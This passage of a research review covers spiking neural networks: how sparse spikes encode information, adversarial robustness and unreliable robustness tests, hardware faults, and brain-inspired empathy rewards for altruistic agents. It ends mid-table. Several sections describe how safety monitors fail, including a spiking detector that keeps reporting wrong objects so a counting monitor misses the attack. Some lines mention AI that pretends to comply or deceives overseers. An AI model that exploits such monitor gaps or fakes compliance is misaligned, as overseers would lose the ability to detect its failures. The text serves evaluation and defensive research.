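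Even when a network spikes rarely, each spike may not have a clear meaning. The spiking ResNet-18 was tested on images from 100 categories, each making up 1 percent of the total. A neuron that fired at all four steps for every picture of a tiger, and only for those, would average 0.04 spikes per image. The actual average is 0.072, so a typical neuron must respond to more than one category. It might respond to a property they share, such as stripes, which would be easy to understand, or to several unrelated properties.

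A single neuron that averages 0.072 spikes over four time steps can carry at most about 0.52 bits of information per image, even if the exact timing of every spike matters. Identifying one of 100 equally likely categories takes log₂(100), or 6.64 bits. The network needs at least 13 such neurons to represent the category, and in practice many more, because neurons carry overlapping information and respond unreliably. Sparse firing therefore forces a network to spread detailed information across many neurons, unless a few fire much more often than the rest.

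The experiments mostly agree. In the spiking ResNet-18, the number of group members firing predicted a neuron's response almost as well as which ones fired, and a neuron's spikes reliably indicated the category only when many others had fired just before it. In the last layer, however, some highly connected neurons were individually informative about the category. Conventional networks show a similar mixture. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but Hu and colleagues also cite units with a clear meaning that changed the output when researchers manipulated them.

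The timing of spikes can also carry information. Bitar and colleagues tested a network that represented each pixel by the time of a single spike within 256 steps. When they moved the input spikes by up to four steps, the network kept only about 60 percent of its original accuracy. An investigator who counted this network's input spikes would learn nothing about the image, because every pixel produces exactly one.

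The sparse spikes in SpikingBrain2.0 are misleading because they are binary digits. The number 7 (111) takes three spikes and 8 (1000) takes one, at a different step, so two nearly equal values have spike patterns with nothing in common. An investigator should convert the spikes back into numbers before interpreting them. The result is about as hard to interpret as a conventional model with rounded activations.

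## Robustness and whether existing safety monitors carry over

When people can't interpret a network well enough to predict its mistakes, they depend on tests and monitors to catch them. Engineers developed both on conventional networks, so a monitor could miss a spiking network's failures, and a standard test could score the network too highly.

Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. For example, an altered stop sign might look normal to a driver while a car's network labels it a speed limit sign.

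This kind of error is different from a misaligned goal, because a car can read a sign correctly or misread it whether its goal is right or wrong. Overseers can still use altered images to test safeguards, because they know the right answer and can check whether a safeguard detected the error.

### Why spikes might filter out small changes

The claim that spiking networks naturally resist adversarial examples is based on the firing threshold, which removes some small input changes but magnifies others. If a change leaves a neuron's spikes as they were, the next layer never receives it. But as the example LIF neuron showed, an even smaller change can make a silent neuron fire. Consistent with this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from theory in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that neurons close to their threshold limit the robustness of directly trained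 spiking networks.

In a large network, small changes may mostly cancel out. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025) proved in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* that wide spiking classifiers with random weights are stable on average. If each of n inputs is either 1 or −1, flipping up to roughly √n of them will probably leave the answer unchanged when n is large. With 10,000 inputs, that is on the order of 100 flips. The proof covers untrained networks without a leak, but in experiments training tended to make the networks more stable.

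An attacker, however, can choose which inputs to change. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs and random weights of typical size 0.01, so its weighted sum is typically about 1 in size. Flipping 100 random inputs shifts the sum by about 0.2, but flipping 100 inputs that all push it the same way shifts it by about 1.6, which is often enough to change whether the neuron fires.

Timing offers another possible defence. In *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) feed the network the most important information first and let it answer before later disturbances build up. On CIFAR-10, they report up to twice the robustness of conventional networks. They credit "meticulously crafted encoding strategies" and control over how long the network runs, so their result is better evidence that designers can use timing as a defence than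 that spiking networks are automatically robust.

### Robustness and data leakage compared

*On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared a conventional image classifier with an equivalent one that used LIF neurons. Both were trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, then run on test images altered by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell in both networks, but the spiking network kept more of it under both standard tests, with the largest advantage on CIFAR-10. The results were published as graphs, without exact figures.

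Spyrou and colleagues also tested the networks against a membership inference attack, in which someone tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training set. They scored the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random new one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

The attack averaged 0.69 on conventional networks and 0.56 on spiking ones across 14 combinations of dataset and network design. The spiking network leaked less in every combination, by 0.07 to 0.30. The largest gap came from a small network on CIFAR-100, where the attack scored 0.88 on the conventional version and 0.58 on the spiking one.

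Spyrou and colleagues suggest that spikes weaken the link between a model and individual training examples. Networks leak most about what they have memorised, so the spiking networks may instead have leaked less because they learned their training data less closely. The comparison doesn't include the accuracies that would help settle this. The attack may also be better suited to conventional networks, and Spyrou and colleagues warn that spiking networks are not immune to more adaptive attacks.

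### How the choice of test changes the result

Testers usually measure a network's robustness by following its gradients to find harmful changes to its input. For spiking networks, they use surrogate gradients. If these are poor approximations, the test misses harmful changes and the network looks more robust than it is.

*Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates and found that a surrogate's exact shape matters much more in testing than in training. The least effective surrogate differed between experiments. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that vanishing gradients make the usual tests unreliable.

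*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) introduced one remedy, ensemble evaluation. Testers attack the network using many surrogates and count an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands every attack.

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, show how much difference this makes. They used CIFAR-10 to test three spiking classifiers that they had trained to resist altered images. Two learned directly as spiking networks, one with random connections and one with a connection pattern copied from a conventional network. The third was a converted conventional network that they trained further. Each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. The figures are accuracies in percent:

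| Test | Random connections | Copied connections | Converted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.4 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| Least effective gradient method | 85.8 | 86.6 | 88.8 |
| Surrogate used in training | 38.8 | 38.3 | 54.8 |
| Most effective single method | 34.3 | 33.6 | 50.4 |
| All 19 methods together | 27.8 | 26.5 | 41.1 |

With the surrogate from training, the converted network seemed to classify 54.8 percent of altered images correctly. The ensemble lowered this to 41.1 percent. It found more errors than any single method because different methods expose weaknesses on different images. A tester who used only the least effective method would have concluded that the alterations did almost no harm. The converted network did better in every row, though, so a single surrogate may sometimes be enough to rank designs.

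Even the ensemble result depends on how thorough each search is. The converted network's accuracy fell to 21.1 percent under a stronger test with the same limit on pixel changes.

Schmolli and colleagues also ran a test that uses only the network's answers, without gradients, which makes it fairer for comparing spiking and conventional networks. They compared the converted network with the conventional one it came from:

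| Attempts allowed per image | Spiking accuracy (%) | Conventional accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| 500 | 52.3 | 61.1 |
| 1,000 | 46.5 | 51.6 |
| 5,000 | 36.3 | 32.7 |

The spiking network did better only in the last row, the result Schmolli and colleagues highlight. It had also received an extra round of robustness training after conversion. It's hard to see a large natural advantage for spikes in these numbers.

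Local learning rules can also make a network look more robust than it is. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) compares backpropagation with three more local methods, in which fixed random connections carry the error signals. On digits, CIFAR-10 and hand gestures, the locally trained networks seemed more robust. But the random connections also made these networks' gradients a poor guide to their weaknesses. An attack that avoided this problem did more damage, and Lin and Sengupta concluded that the apparent robustness was "largely an artifact". They saw the same pattern in conventional networks trained with these methods, so spikes weren't the cause.

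Under the better test, spiking networks still withstood altered images better than conventional ones did. Lin and Sengupta attribute this to spikes turning continuous values into discrete ones, which can remove part of a small change. This is probably the best evidence here for some natural resistance, but it comes from small networks.

A weak test can also make a defence less effective. Developers often make networks more robust by training them on altered images. If the test they use to search for harmful alterations can't find them, the network never learns to handle them.

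### Sparse gradients and the cost in accuracy

Some spiking networks score well on these tests without any special training. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) reports that an 18-layer classifier got 34.3 percent of altered CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 22.7 percent for a spiking network that other researchers had trained to resist alterations. On unaltered images, however, the classifier got only 73.8 percent right, compared with 92.7 percent for the other network.

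Luu and Luu trace the robustness to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. One source is max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image and gives the others a gradient of zero. They replaced it with average pooling, which spreads the gradient across the patch. The table gives the same classifier's accuracy, in percent, before and after the change:

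| Dataset | Unaltered, max pooling | Unaltered, average pooling | Altered, max pooling | Altered, average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10 as camera events | 75.2 | 77.8 | 21.5 | 13.9 |

Denser gradients raised accuracy on ordinary images by one to three points but lowered it on altered images by five to nine points. Luu and Luu attribute this to training and testing sharing much of the same gradient pathway. When many gradient entries are zero, there is less information both for improving the network in training and for finding its weaknesses in testing.

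That explanation leaves open whether the network is less sensitive or only harder to test. Luu and Luu checked that the gradients were well defined, but they acknowledge that obscured gradients may have affected their results. A gradient-free test would help distinguish the two possibilities. Max pooling is also common in conventional networks, so only part of the effect comes from spikes. The spiking neurons still produced some sparsity after the change.

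### A detector that keeps reporting objects

Tests like these happen before release, but in *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) found a problem that could affect monitoring afterward. They studied object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture, label them and give each a confidence score. A self-driving car might use one to find pedestrians. When a standard attack defeats a conventional detector, most of the boxes disappear, so a monitor can count detections and raise an alarm if the number drops.

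Kang and Baek used 1,000 everyday photographs to run the same test on four spiking detectors and the conventional detectors they derive from. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector puts the right labels in the right places.

One spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, kept about 71 percent of its detections while its accuracy fell from 0.528 to 0.042. YOLOv3-tiny, the related conventional detector, lost 99.6 percent of its detections. In one photograph where five detections had been correct, YOLOv3-tiny now reported no objects, while EMS-YOLO still reported five, all in places where there were none.

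To measure this difference, Kang and Baek defined a quality corruption index:

index = percentage of accuracy lost − percentage of detections lost

EMS-YOLO lost 92.0 percent of its accuracy and 29.0 percent of its detections, which gives an index of +63.0. A value near zero means accuracy and detections fall together, which a counting monitor depends on. A high positive value means the detector keeps reporting objects but gets them wrong.

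| Detector | Largest pixel change | Accuracy lost (%) | Detections lost (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO (spiking) | 2/255 | 59.1 | 75.4 | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO (spiking) | 4/255 | 81.0 | 72.2 | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO (spiking) | 8/255 | 92.0 | 29.0 | +63.0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny (conventional) | 8/255 | 95.9 | 99.6 | −3.7 |
| SpikeYOLO (spiking) | 8/255 | 91.1 | 85.6 | +5.5 |
| SpikingYOLOX (spiking) | 4/255 | 96.8 | 99.2 | −2.4 |
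| Adv-SpikingYOLOX (spiking) | 4/255 | 95.2 | 99.2 | −4.0 |

Larger alterations made EMS-YOLO less accurate but left it with more detections than smaller ones did, so a monitor that counts detections would show a mild attack more clearly than a severe one. A 29 percent drop in detections might still be noticeable in a factory where the number of objects hardly changes, but on a road, where the number changes all the time, it could be mistaken for a quieter street.

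Kang and Baek examined five common safeguards, and none restored normal performance. Two of them, a counting monitor and a measure of lost detections, could hardly have worked, since both depend on the count. The other three had more of a chance:

- Filtering the images raised accuracy to 0.249 at best. It also raised the share of lost detections from 31.5 percent to between 58 and 75 percent. This makes the failure easier to notice, which would help a vehicle that can stop safely when its detector fails.
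- Training on altered images did more harm than good. In the longest run, accuracy on normal images fell from 0.59 to 0.16, while accuracy on altered images only rose from 0.05 to 0.08.
- Certification estimates the worst case by testing against the strongest available attack. For EMS-YOLO, the strongest attack did not produce the least visible failure.

The index was +63.0 when the test used 10 steps of optimisation, +5.6 with 100 steps, and +0.4 with a stronger optimiser, which removed 89 percent of the detections. Most of the effect therefore disappeared under more thorough optimisation, and EMS-YOLO then failed much as a conventional detector does. This makes the finding less general, but evaluators who used only the strongest test would have missed the silent failure.

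The effect also depended on access to the network's gradients. Alterations Kang and Baek made for other detectors didn't reproduce it in EMS-YOLO.

Spikes alone can't be the cause, because the other three spiking detectors lost most of their detections. Kang and Baek note that only EMS-YOLO meets their three conditions for running on neuromorphic chips: all-or-nothing spikes, additions without multiplications, and no dense matrix calculations. But EMS-YOLO also differs from the others in its architecture, so one model isn't enough to tell which feature matters. Compressing YOLOv3-tiny by rounding its numbers to 8 or 4 bits, or by removing up to 70 percent of its connections, didn't produce the effect. Kang and Baek acknowledge that the effect might occur in other conventional detectors, since they know of no earlier work that measured whether accuracy and detections fall together.

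A better monitor may be possible, because EMS-YOLO's false detections tended to have lower confidence, smaller boxes and less varied labels, all of which software can measure without the right answer. The severity varied so much between images that no single alarm threshold would suit them all. The index can't serve as a monitor during use, because someone has to label the objects first, but developers could use it before release to check whether a counting monitor's assumption holds for a new detector.

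Monitors for spiking language models need a similar check. For example, a classifier that learned to recognise deception from Qwen3-4B's activations might not recognise it in SpikingBrain2.0, because the conversion changed the attention layers. We can't predict the result from Kang and Baek's experiment, since a misplaced box is very different from a deceptive answer, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume the monitor will still work.

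### Faults in the hardware

Chips can also fail without an attacker, when components wear out or radiation flips bits in memory. Spyrou and colleagues review experiments in which engineers deliberately introduced such faults. Neurons stuck firing did the most harm, while dead neurons and changes in spike timing did less. The output layer was the most vulnerable.

Sparse firing helps explain why a neuron stuck firing is worse than a dead one. In the spiking ResNet-18 from the previous section, a neuron fired in about 1.8 percent of time steps on average. Such a neuron would be wrong in about 1.8 percent of steps if it died, but in the other 98.2 percent if it stuck firing, and its extra spikes could make later neurons fire too. The network's answer is often the output neuron with the most spikes, so a stuck output neuron could determine the answer every time, and a robot whose "path clear"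 neuron was stuck would keep driving even when the path was blocked.

Faulty connections generally did less harm than faulty neurons. The exceptions are connections stuck at large positive values, which make the receiving neuron fire too easily. In digital memory, the damage depends on which bit flips. For an 8-bit weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the stored value by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 128. In experiments on a hardware implementation, some faults in the memory that controls where spikes go were also critical, because an error there can rewire the network.

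Some spiking systems tolerate missing spikes well. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (Theilman and Aimone, 2026) studied a spiking algorithm for solving partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow. The algorithm could lose up to 32 percent of its neurons or 90 percent of its spikes before its accuracy fell significantly. The tests did not add false spikes, so they don't show that the algorithm would tolerate neurons stuck firing.

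A counting monitor works well for stuck neurons. One design counts a neuron's output spikes and resets the count whenever an input spike arrives, so a neuron that keeps firing without input soon triggers an alarm. The chip can then switch that neuron off, which replaces the most harmful fault with a milder one. Developers can prepare a network for losing neurons by training it with dropout, which silences random neurons so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Designers can build three copies of the output layer and take a majority vote. None of these measures would catch EMS-YOLO's false detections, because its neurons were working as designed.

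Engineers can also store a short test on the chip and run it whenever the chip is idle. If the chip keeps learning, the correct responses may change along with its weights. Someone would then have to update the test without accepting a fault or an undesirable learned behaviour as normal.

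## Pain, dopamine and empathy circuits built into spiking agents

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing wants to build some of the protection against a network's failures into the network itself, instead of leaving it all to outside tests, monitors and backups. The group has given small spiking agents simulated pain, mirror neurons and dopamine, so that they learn to relieve another agent's distress. The agents use spiking neurons and also copy the brain's organisation, so it isn't obvious which of the two makes them help.

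### The argument for built-in empathy

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that people supervising an AI much more capable than themselves could no longer judge its work well enough to give useful feedback, and that the AI might only pretend to comply. They also argue that a system trained on rules imposed from outside doesn't understand what the rules are for, so it can fail in situations nobody foresaw.

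In their account, human morality grew out of the care that mammals give their young, not out of rules, and that care gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They want AI to develop in a similar order, starting with a sense of self that includes an awareness of how its actions affect others. Theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and affective empathy (sharing what they feel) would build on that. Developers would have to start early, while they can still control the system.

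The contrast with rules is somewhat overstated, since preference training also teaches a network to generalise from examples. Zeng and colleagues pair empathy with external oversight, in which there are "inviolable red lines" and people make the final decisions. They point out that an AI with a good theory of mind would be better at deceiving people, and that an AI acting on its own sense of justice might not choose what people would want in a moral dilemma. Their long-term goal goes beyond alignment in the usual sense, because they expect superintelligent AI to help people revise human values.

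### Artificial pain as a prediction error

Vallverdú, Talanov and colleagues (2016) had already simulated the chemistry of emotion in spiking networks. In *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems*, they triggered a dopamine release in a simulated brain circuit and recorded a burst of extra spikes. They didn't test whether this changed how an agent treated others.

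Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, connected a simulated emotion to helping. They began with pain, which they based on the free energy principle, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensations and tries to keep its errors small. An injured body behaves unexpectedly, so they use prediction error as a measure of damage:

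FE = ½[s_v − g_v(φ)]² + ½[s_p − g_p(φ)]² + ½[φ − g(φ′, a′)]²

Here φ is a robot's estimate of its body's current state. The first two terms compare what the robot sees (s_v) and what it senses of its own position (s_p) with what the estimate predicts. The third compares the estimate with the state that should have followed from the previous state φ′ and the last action a′. A broken camera would raise the first term, and a broken motor would raise the third.

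In the experiment, the agent is a pentagon on a grid, and the error is the sum of the squared distances between the predicted and actual positions of its five corners. Colliding with a dangerous object reverses the agent's steering, so a command to move right moves it left. Each corner then ends up two squares, or 50 units, from its predicted position, and the error is 5 × 50² = 12,500. Any error above zero, whatever its size, puts the agent in the same pain state. In one run, the agent hit the object at step 19 and stayed in that state until step 82, when it reached a safe zone that repaired it.

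With this definition, nobody needs to list every possible injury in advance. But an unexpected movement isn't always harmful. If someone pulled a robot out of the path of a car, its position would differ from the one it predicted, and it would register pain. Feng and colleagues call the pain model "just a prototype".

### How an agent learns to recognise distress

The agent also needs to connect its own pain with the signs of pain in others. Mirror neurons fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. One theory is that they form because animals see and hear their own actions. A crying baby hears itself cry, so the sound becomes linked to the crying and, through that, to the feeling that made it cry.

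Feng and colleagues reproduced this with 40 emotion neurons, 50 motor neurons and 40 perception neurons. The agent's "cry" is a change of colour:

1. A collision puts the agent in the pain state, and 20 of its emotion neurons fire.
2. Fixed connections pass this activity to motor neurons, which turn the agent from green to red.
3. About 200 milliseconds later, the agent perceives its own colour and the perception neurons for red fire. The motor neurons are still firing.
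4. STDP strengthens the connections from those perception neurons to the motor neurons, because perception spikes now come just before further motor spikes.

The settings strongly favour strengthening over weakening connections. A perception spike 5 milliseconds before a motor spike adds 0.15 to the connection's weight, while one 5 milliseconds after the motor spike subtracts only 0.006.

After 100 rounds of training, seeing another agent turn red activates the same motor neurons. Feedback connections from these neurons then activate the emotion neurons for pain, which puts the observer in much the same internal state as if it had collided itself.

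The agent doesn't turn red, though. Some of its motor neurons, called anti-mirror neurons, gate the colour change. STDP gives them inhibitory connections from the perception neurons, so they fire when the agent itself is in pain but stay silent when it only sees red. This lets the agent tell its own pain from someone else's. Without these neurons, two agents could each keep turning red at the sight of the other.

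The rescue test is based on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions. Agent B wanders through a danger zone, hits an object and turns red. Agent A is on the other side of a wall, next to a switch that only it can reach. When A touches the switch by accident, the wall opens. B escapes and turns green, A's pain neurons stop firing, and this relief acts as a reward. A then learns the quickest way to the switch.

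A learns that route conventionally, using a table of the estimated value of each action in each position. The spiking network supplies the signal that makes the rescue worthwhile, but doesn't learn how to carry it out.

### From shared distress to a dopamine signal

In the group's later model, a spiking network makes the decisions too. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, which they revised in November 2025, copy a pathway in which activity in a pain-related brain area suppresses the release of dopamine. Perceived distress activates the emotion neurons, and these inhibit the dopamine neurons. If the other agent recovers, the inhibition stops and the dopamine neurons fire more. The model turns their firing rate into a reward:

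δ(t) = S(t) − P(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + 0.2 · δ(t)

D(t) = 30 · δ(t)

R(t) = R_task(t) + D(t)

S is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons and P is the rate the model predicts. D is the empathy reward, R_task is the reward for the agent's own task, and R is the total reward used to train the agent's choices.

Suppose the dopamine neurons fire at a rate of 0.8 normally and 0.2 when a companion is in distress (these rates are only for illustration). When the distress begins, δ is −0.6 and the agent receives a penalty of 18. The expected rate then falls, so the penalty shrinks to 14.4 at the next step and 1.9 after ten steps. If the agent helps at that point, the firing rate jumps back to 0.8, well above the expected 0.26, and the agent receives a reward of about 16, compared with 10 for reaching its own goal.

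An agent that can't help, or doesn't, therefore gets used to the distress within about ten steps. The equations penalise the start of distress and reward its end, with little penalty in between. The penalties and rewards cancel out over a complete cycle, so an agent should gain nothing by causing distress in order to relieve it. But the learning rule mainly credits the most recent actions, so it might reward the agent for the relief without penalising it for the harm.

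That rule is reward-modulated STDP, a three-factor rule with R as the broadcast signal and eligibility traces that fade with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The model's inputs are the agent's position and a single value for the companion's emotional state, −1 for distress and 0 otherwise. Each possible action has a group of 50 neurons, and the agent takes the action whose group fires most. The model has about 16,000 parameters.

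### Adjusting the level of empathy

Zhao and colleagues first tested the model in a rescue task with two agents. Agent A loses a point for every step and earns 10 for reaching its own goal. If it goes to a different square first, agent B turns from red to green. To vary A's empathy, the researchers added inhibitory inputs to some of its emotion neurons and measured how strongly the neurons for negative emotion still fired.

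| Empathy level (%) | Rescues in every 10 episodes, after training |
|---|---|
| 95 | 10 |
| 70 | 5 to 9 |
| 45 | 3 to 6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Agents at 80 percent or above helped almost regardless of distance, even when they had nearly reached their own goal. Those in the middle helped mainly when the detour was short. Helping began once the empathy reward exceeded 47.3 percent of the total reward, or about 9 points when the task was worth 10.

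The sacrifice was fairly small. Selfish agents spent about 5 points on steps, while highly empathic ones spent about 12 in a later test and still reached their own goal every time. Zhao and colleagues also note that more empathic agents helped more, as more empathic people do in psychological experiments. This similarity is weak support for the model, since the empathy setting directly increases the reward for helping.

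The second test was a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. When an agent clears a drift, every agent gains 6 points but the one that cleared it loses 4, so each agent scores more by leaving the work to the others. The agents cleared 8.53 drifts on average with full empathy and 0.29 with none.

Zhao and colleagues also paired agents with different levels of empathy. An agent at 75 percent left more of the work to a fully empathic partner. When its partner was at 50 percent, the same agent waited until the partner had cleared a drift and shown distress from doing so before clearing any itself. With a partner that hardly ever helped, it went back to clearing drifts steadily.

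These results don't isolate concern for others, because the same emotion neurons respond to an agent's own distress. All three agents start the game in a negative state because there is so much snow, so inhibiting these neurons should weaken an agent's reason to improve its own situation as well as its reason to help.

The third test used two small humanoid Nao robots. One learned to associate the forced bending of its arm with pain. When someone bent the other robot's arm, the first called out "Stop it!" The researchers fed the second robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's perception neurons, so the first robot didn't recognise the injury by sight.

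### Smashing the vat

In a well-known Chinese story, the young Sima Guang breaks a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turns this story into a test of whether an agent will damage property to rescue someone but otherwise leave it intact.

The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets no explicit reward for rescuing anyone or for keeping vats intact. It can smash the vats next to it. If it steps into one, it stays trapped until the episode ends, which gives it some experience of the other person's predicament.

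The method uses no pain signal. The agent keeps 30 estimates, Q₁ to Q₃₀, of how much reward it could collect if the world's rewards were random. To judge an action's effect on someone else, it applies these estimates to the other person's situation:

R_emp = average of [Q_i(s_other, a) − Q_i(s_other, ∅)]

Here s_other is the other person's situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose each square holds a random reward between 0 and 1, and someone in a vat can reach only one square. That person can expect a reward of 0.5. Smashing the vat gives access to four more squares, and the best of five random rewards averages 0.83, so in this simplified case the rescue earns an empathy reward of 0.33. The agent is rewarded for giving others more options, which often helps them. But if someone were hiding in the vat from an attacker, the agent would still have a reason to smash it.

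A second term penalises actions that reduce the agent's own expected rewards in these imagined worlds, which discourages it from destroying vats. The table gives the share of people rescued at the end of training:

| Position of the trapped person | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest route to the goal | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
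| Off to one side | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Near the route, in a C-shaped layout | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Beside an empty vat that a direct rescue would also break | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

With the person off to one side, the rescue rate rose from 0.000 with the task reward alone to 0.998 with both the empathy term and the damage penalty added. Adding only the empathy term gave the same result. In the first row, an agent with no concern for anyone rescued almost everybody because the vat was in its way, so the rescue rate alone is weak evidence of an agent's motives. When only the damage penalty was added, that agent almost always left the person in the vat.

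The penalty helped when nobody was trapped. In the simplest such layout, 99 percent of vats survived with both the penalty and the empathy term, but less than 1 percent survived with the empathy term alone.

The main experiments used a standard non-spiking design for images, with three convolutional layers and ReLU units. In an additional test, Tong and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with spiking LIF neurons and trained the network with surrogate gradients. The agents again performed well, and they describe their method as "essentially model independent".

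### Whether spikes contribute to the altruism

Empathy-like rewards were in use on conventional networks before the group built its spiking models. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, added one to a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action from experience. Their Empathic DQN imagines swapping places with another agent and estimates how good that position would be for itself. It then trains a second network towards a weighted average:

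target = β · [r + γ · max Q(s′)] + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s′ swapped)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. The designer sets β, the agent's selfishness. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it uses only its estimate of the other agent's value.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a wandering cat. Either can injure the other in a collision, and the robot earns a point for every step it survives. A selfish robot has an incentive to injure the cat because the cat then leaves, which removes the only danger to the robot. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time.

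In the other test, a robot shares nine batteries with a person. The first battery that each collects is worth 1 point, the second 0.9 and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 points, whereas a five-to-four split gives the two a combined 7.4. The split was most equal at β = 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the person, who was moving at random.

The spiking model did much better than Empathic DQN when Zhao and colleagues compared them in the snowdrift game:

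| Method | Drifts cleared (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Spiking model, high empathy | 8.5 |
| Agents trained on shared rewards | 6.71 |
| Agents that dislike inequality | 6.2 |
| Empathic DQN | 4.59 |
| Ordinary DQN | 4.28 |
| Spiking model, no empathy | 0.29 |

The table's last row makes it hard to attribute the high score to spikes. Without empathy, the spiking agents cleared far fewer drifts than an ordinary DQN, even though clearing one still gains an agent 2 points overall. The high score therefore depends on the empathy reward. The methods also differ in their rewards and learning rules, so the table can't isolate the effect of spikes. A fair test would give the same dopamine reward to a conventional network. The vat experiments come closest to this, and there the altruism persisted when conventional neurons were replaced with spiking ones.

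Mirror neurons don't require spikes either. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small conventional networks on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad. Some developed internal patterns that responded similarly to their own distress and their partner's. This happened when the network was a suitable size and its representations of itself and its partner overlapped.

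In Zhao and colleagues' model, the decision network receives only a −1 or a 0 about the companion. One line of ordinary code that translated red into −1 could supply the same information. The agent helps because of the reward, but there are still reasons to use spikes in a small robot. The spiking circuit learns the connection between red and −1 from the agent's own experience, and it might do so with little energy on a neuromorphic chip.

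### How much depends on the designers

Zhao and colleagues chose to make altruism the agent's first duty and set the factor of 30 that gives empathy its weight, though calling the motivation "intrinsic" can suggest that the agent arrived at it independently. With a factor of 15, the reward for helping in the worked example would have been about 8 instead of 16, less than the 10 points for the agent's own goal. Tong and colleagues also had to choose weights, and when these were too small, their agents smashed empty vats to take a shortcut.

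*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes non-spiking agents that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A preset weight λ determines how much an agent values its partner's result compared with its own. At λ = 0, agents gave their partner's result no weight, and learning to predict the partner did not lead them to cooperate.

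Zhao and colleagues could reply that any trained system gets its priorities from somewhere. Their main argument against explicit rules is that nobody can list every ethical situation, whereas an agent that draws on its own experience can respond to new ones. In Bussmann and colleagues' test, a fixed penalty of 100 points for injuring the cat also protected it, but the designers had foreseen that harm. Empathy would be more useful for harms that designers miss.

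The experiments hardly test this advantage. They vary the agents' positions and the distances between them, but distress always looks the same and the remedy is always available. A better test would be to train an agent on collisions and then give it a companion that has run out of power.

The worlds are also tiny. SpikingBrain2.0 has about 300,000 times as many parameters as Zhao and colleagues' model, and a language model can affect people in ways that wouldn't show up as a change of colour. Bussmann and colleagues add that their agent needs a hand-coded way to swap places with another agent, considers only one other agent and assumes that others want what it wants. That last assumption would be wrong if, for example, a robot that values plugging itself into a wall socket applied it to a cat.

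### Hidden, false and ignored distress

An agent of this kind can respond only to distress it perceives. Zhao and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the 8-by-8 snowdrift world each agent could see:

| Empathy level (%) | Full view | 5-by-5 view | 3-by-3 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.53 | 8.22 | 6.79 |
| 75 | 8.42 | 7.89 | 5.99 |
| 50 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 4.91 |
| 25 | 1.27 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
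| 0 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Highly empathic agents coped well with the moderate limit but cleared noticeably fewer drifts with the smallest view. Agents at 25 and 50 percent empathy did better with the moderate limit than with a full view. Zhao and colleagues think these agents relied less on others to do the work when they couldn't see them. Even with limited views, every agent in view displayed its distress openly, whereas people often hide pain, and some victims of a decision are far away or haven't been born yet.

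Distress can also be fake. In another test, the companion pretended to be in distress half the time when it was safe, and it wandered back into danger after being rescued. These are totals over ten trials with a helper at 95 percent empathy:

| Companion | Genuine rescues | False alarms answered | Own task completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
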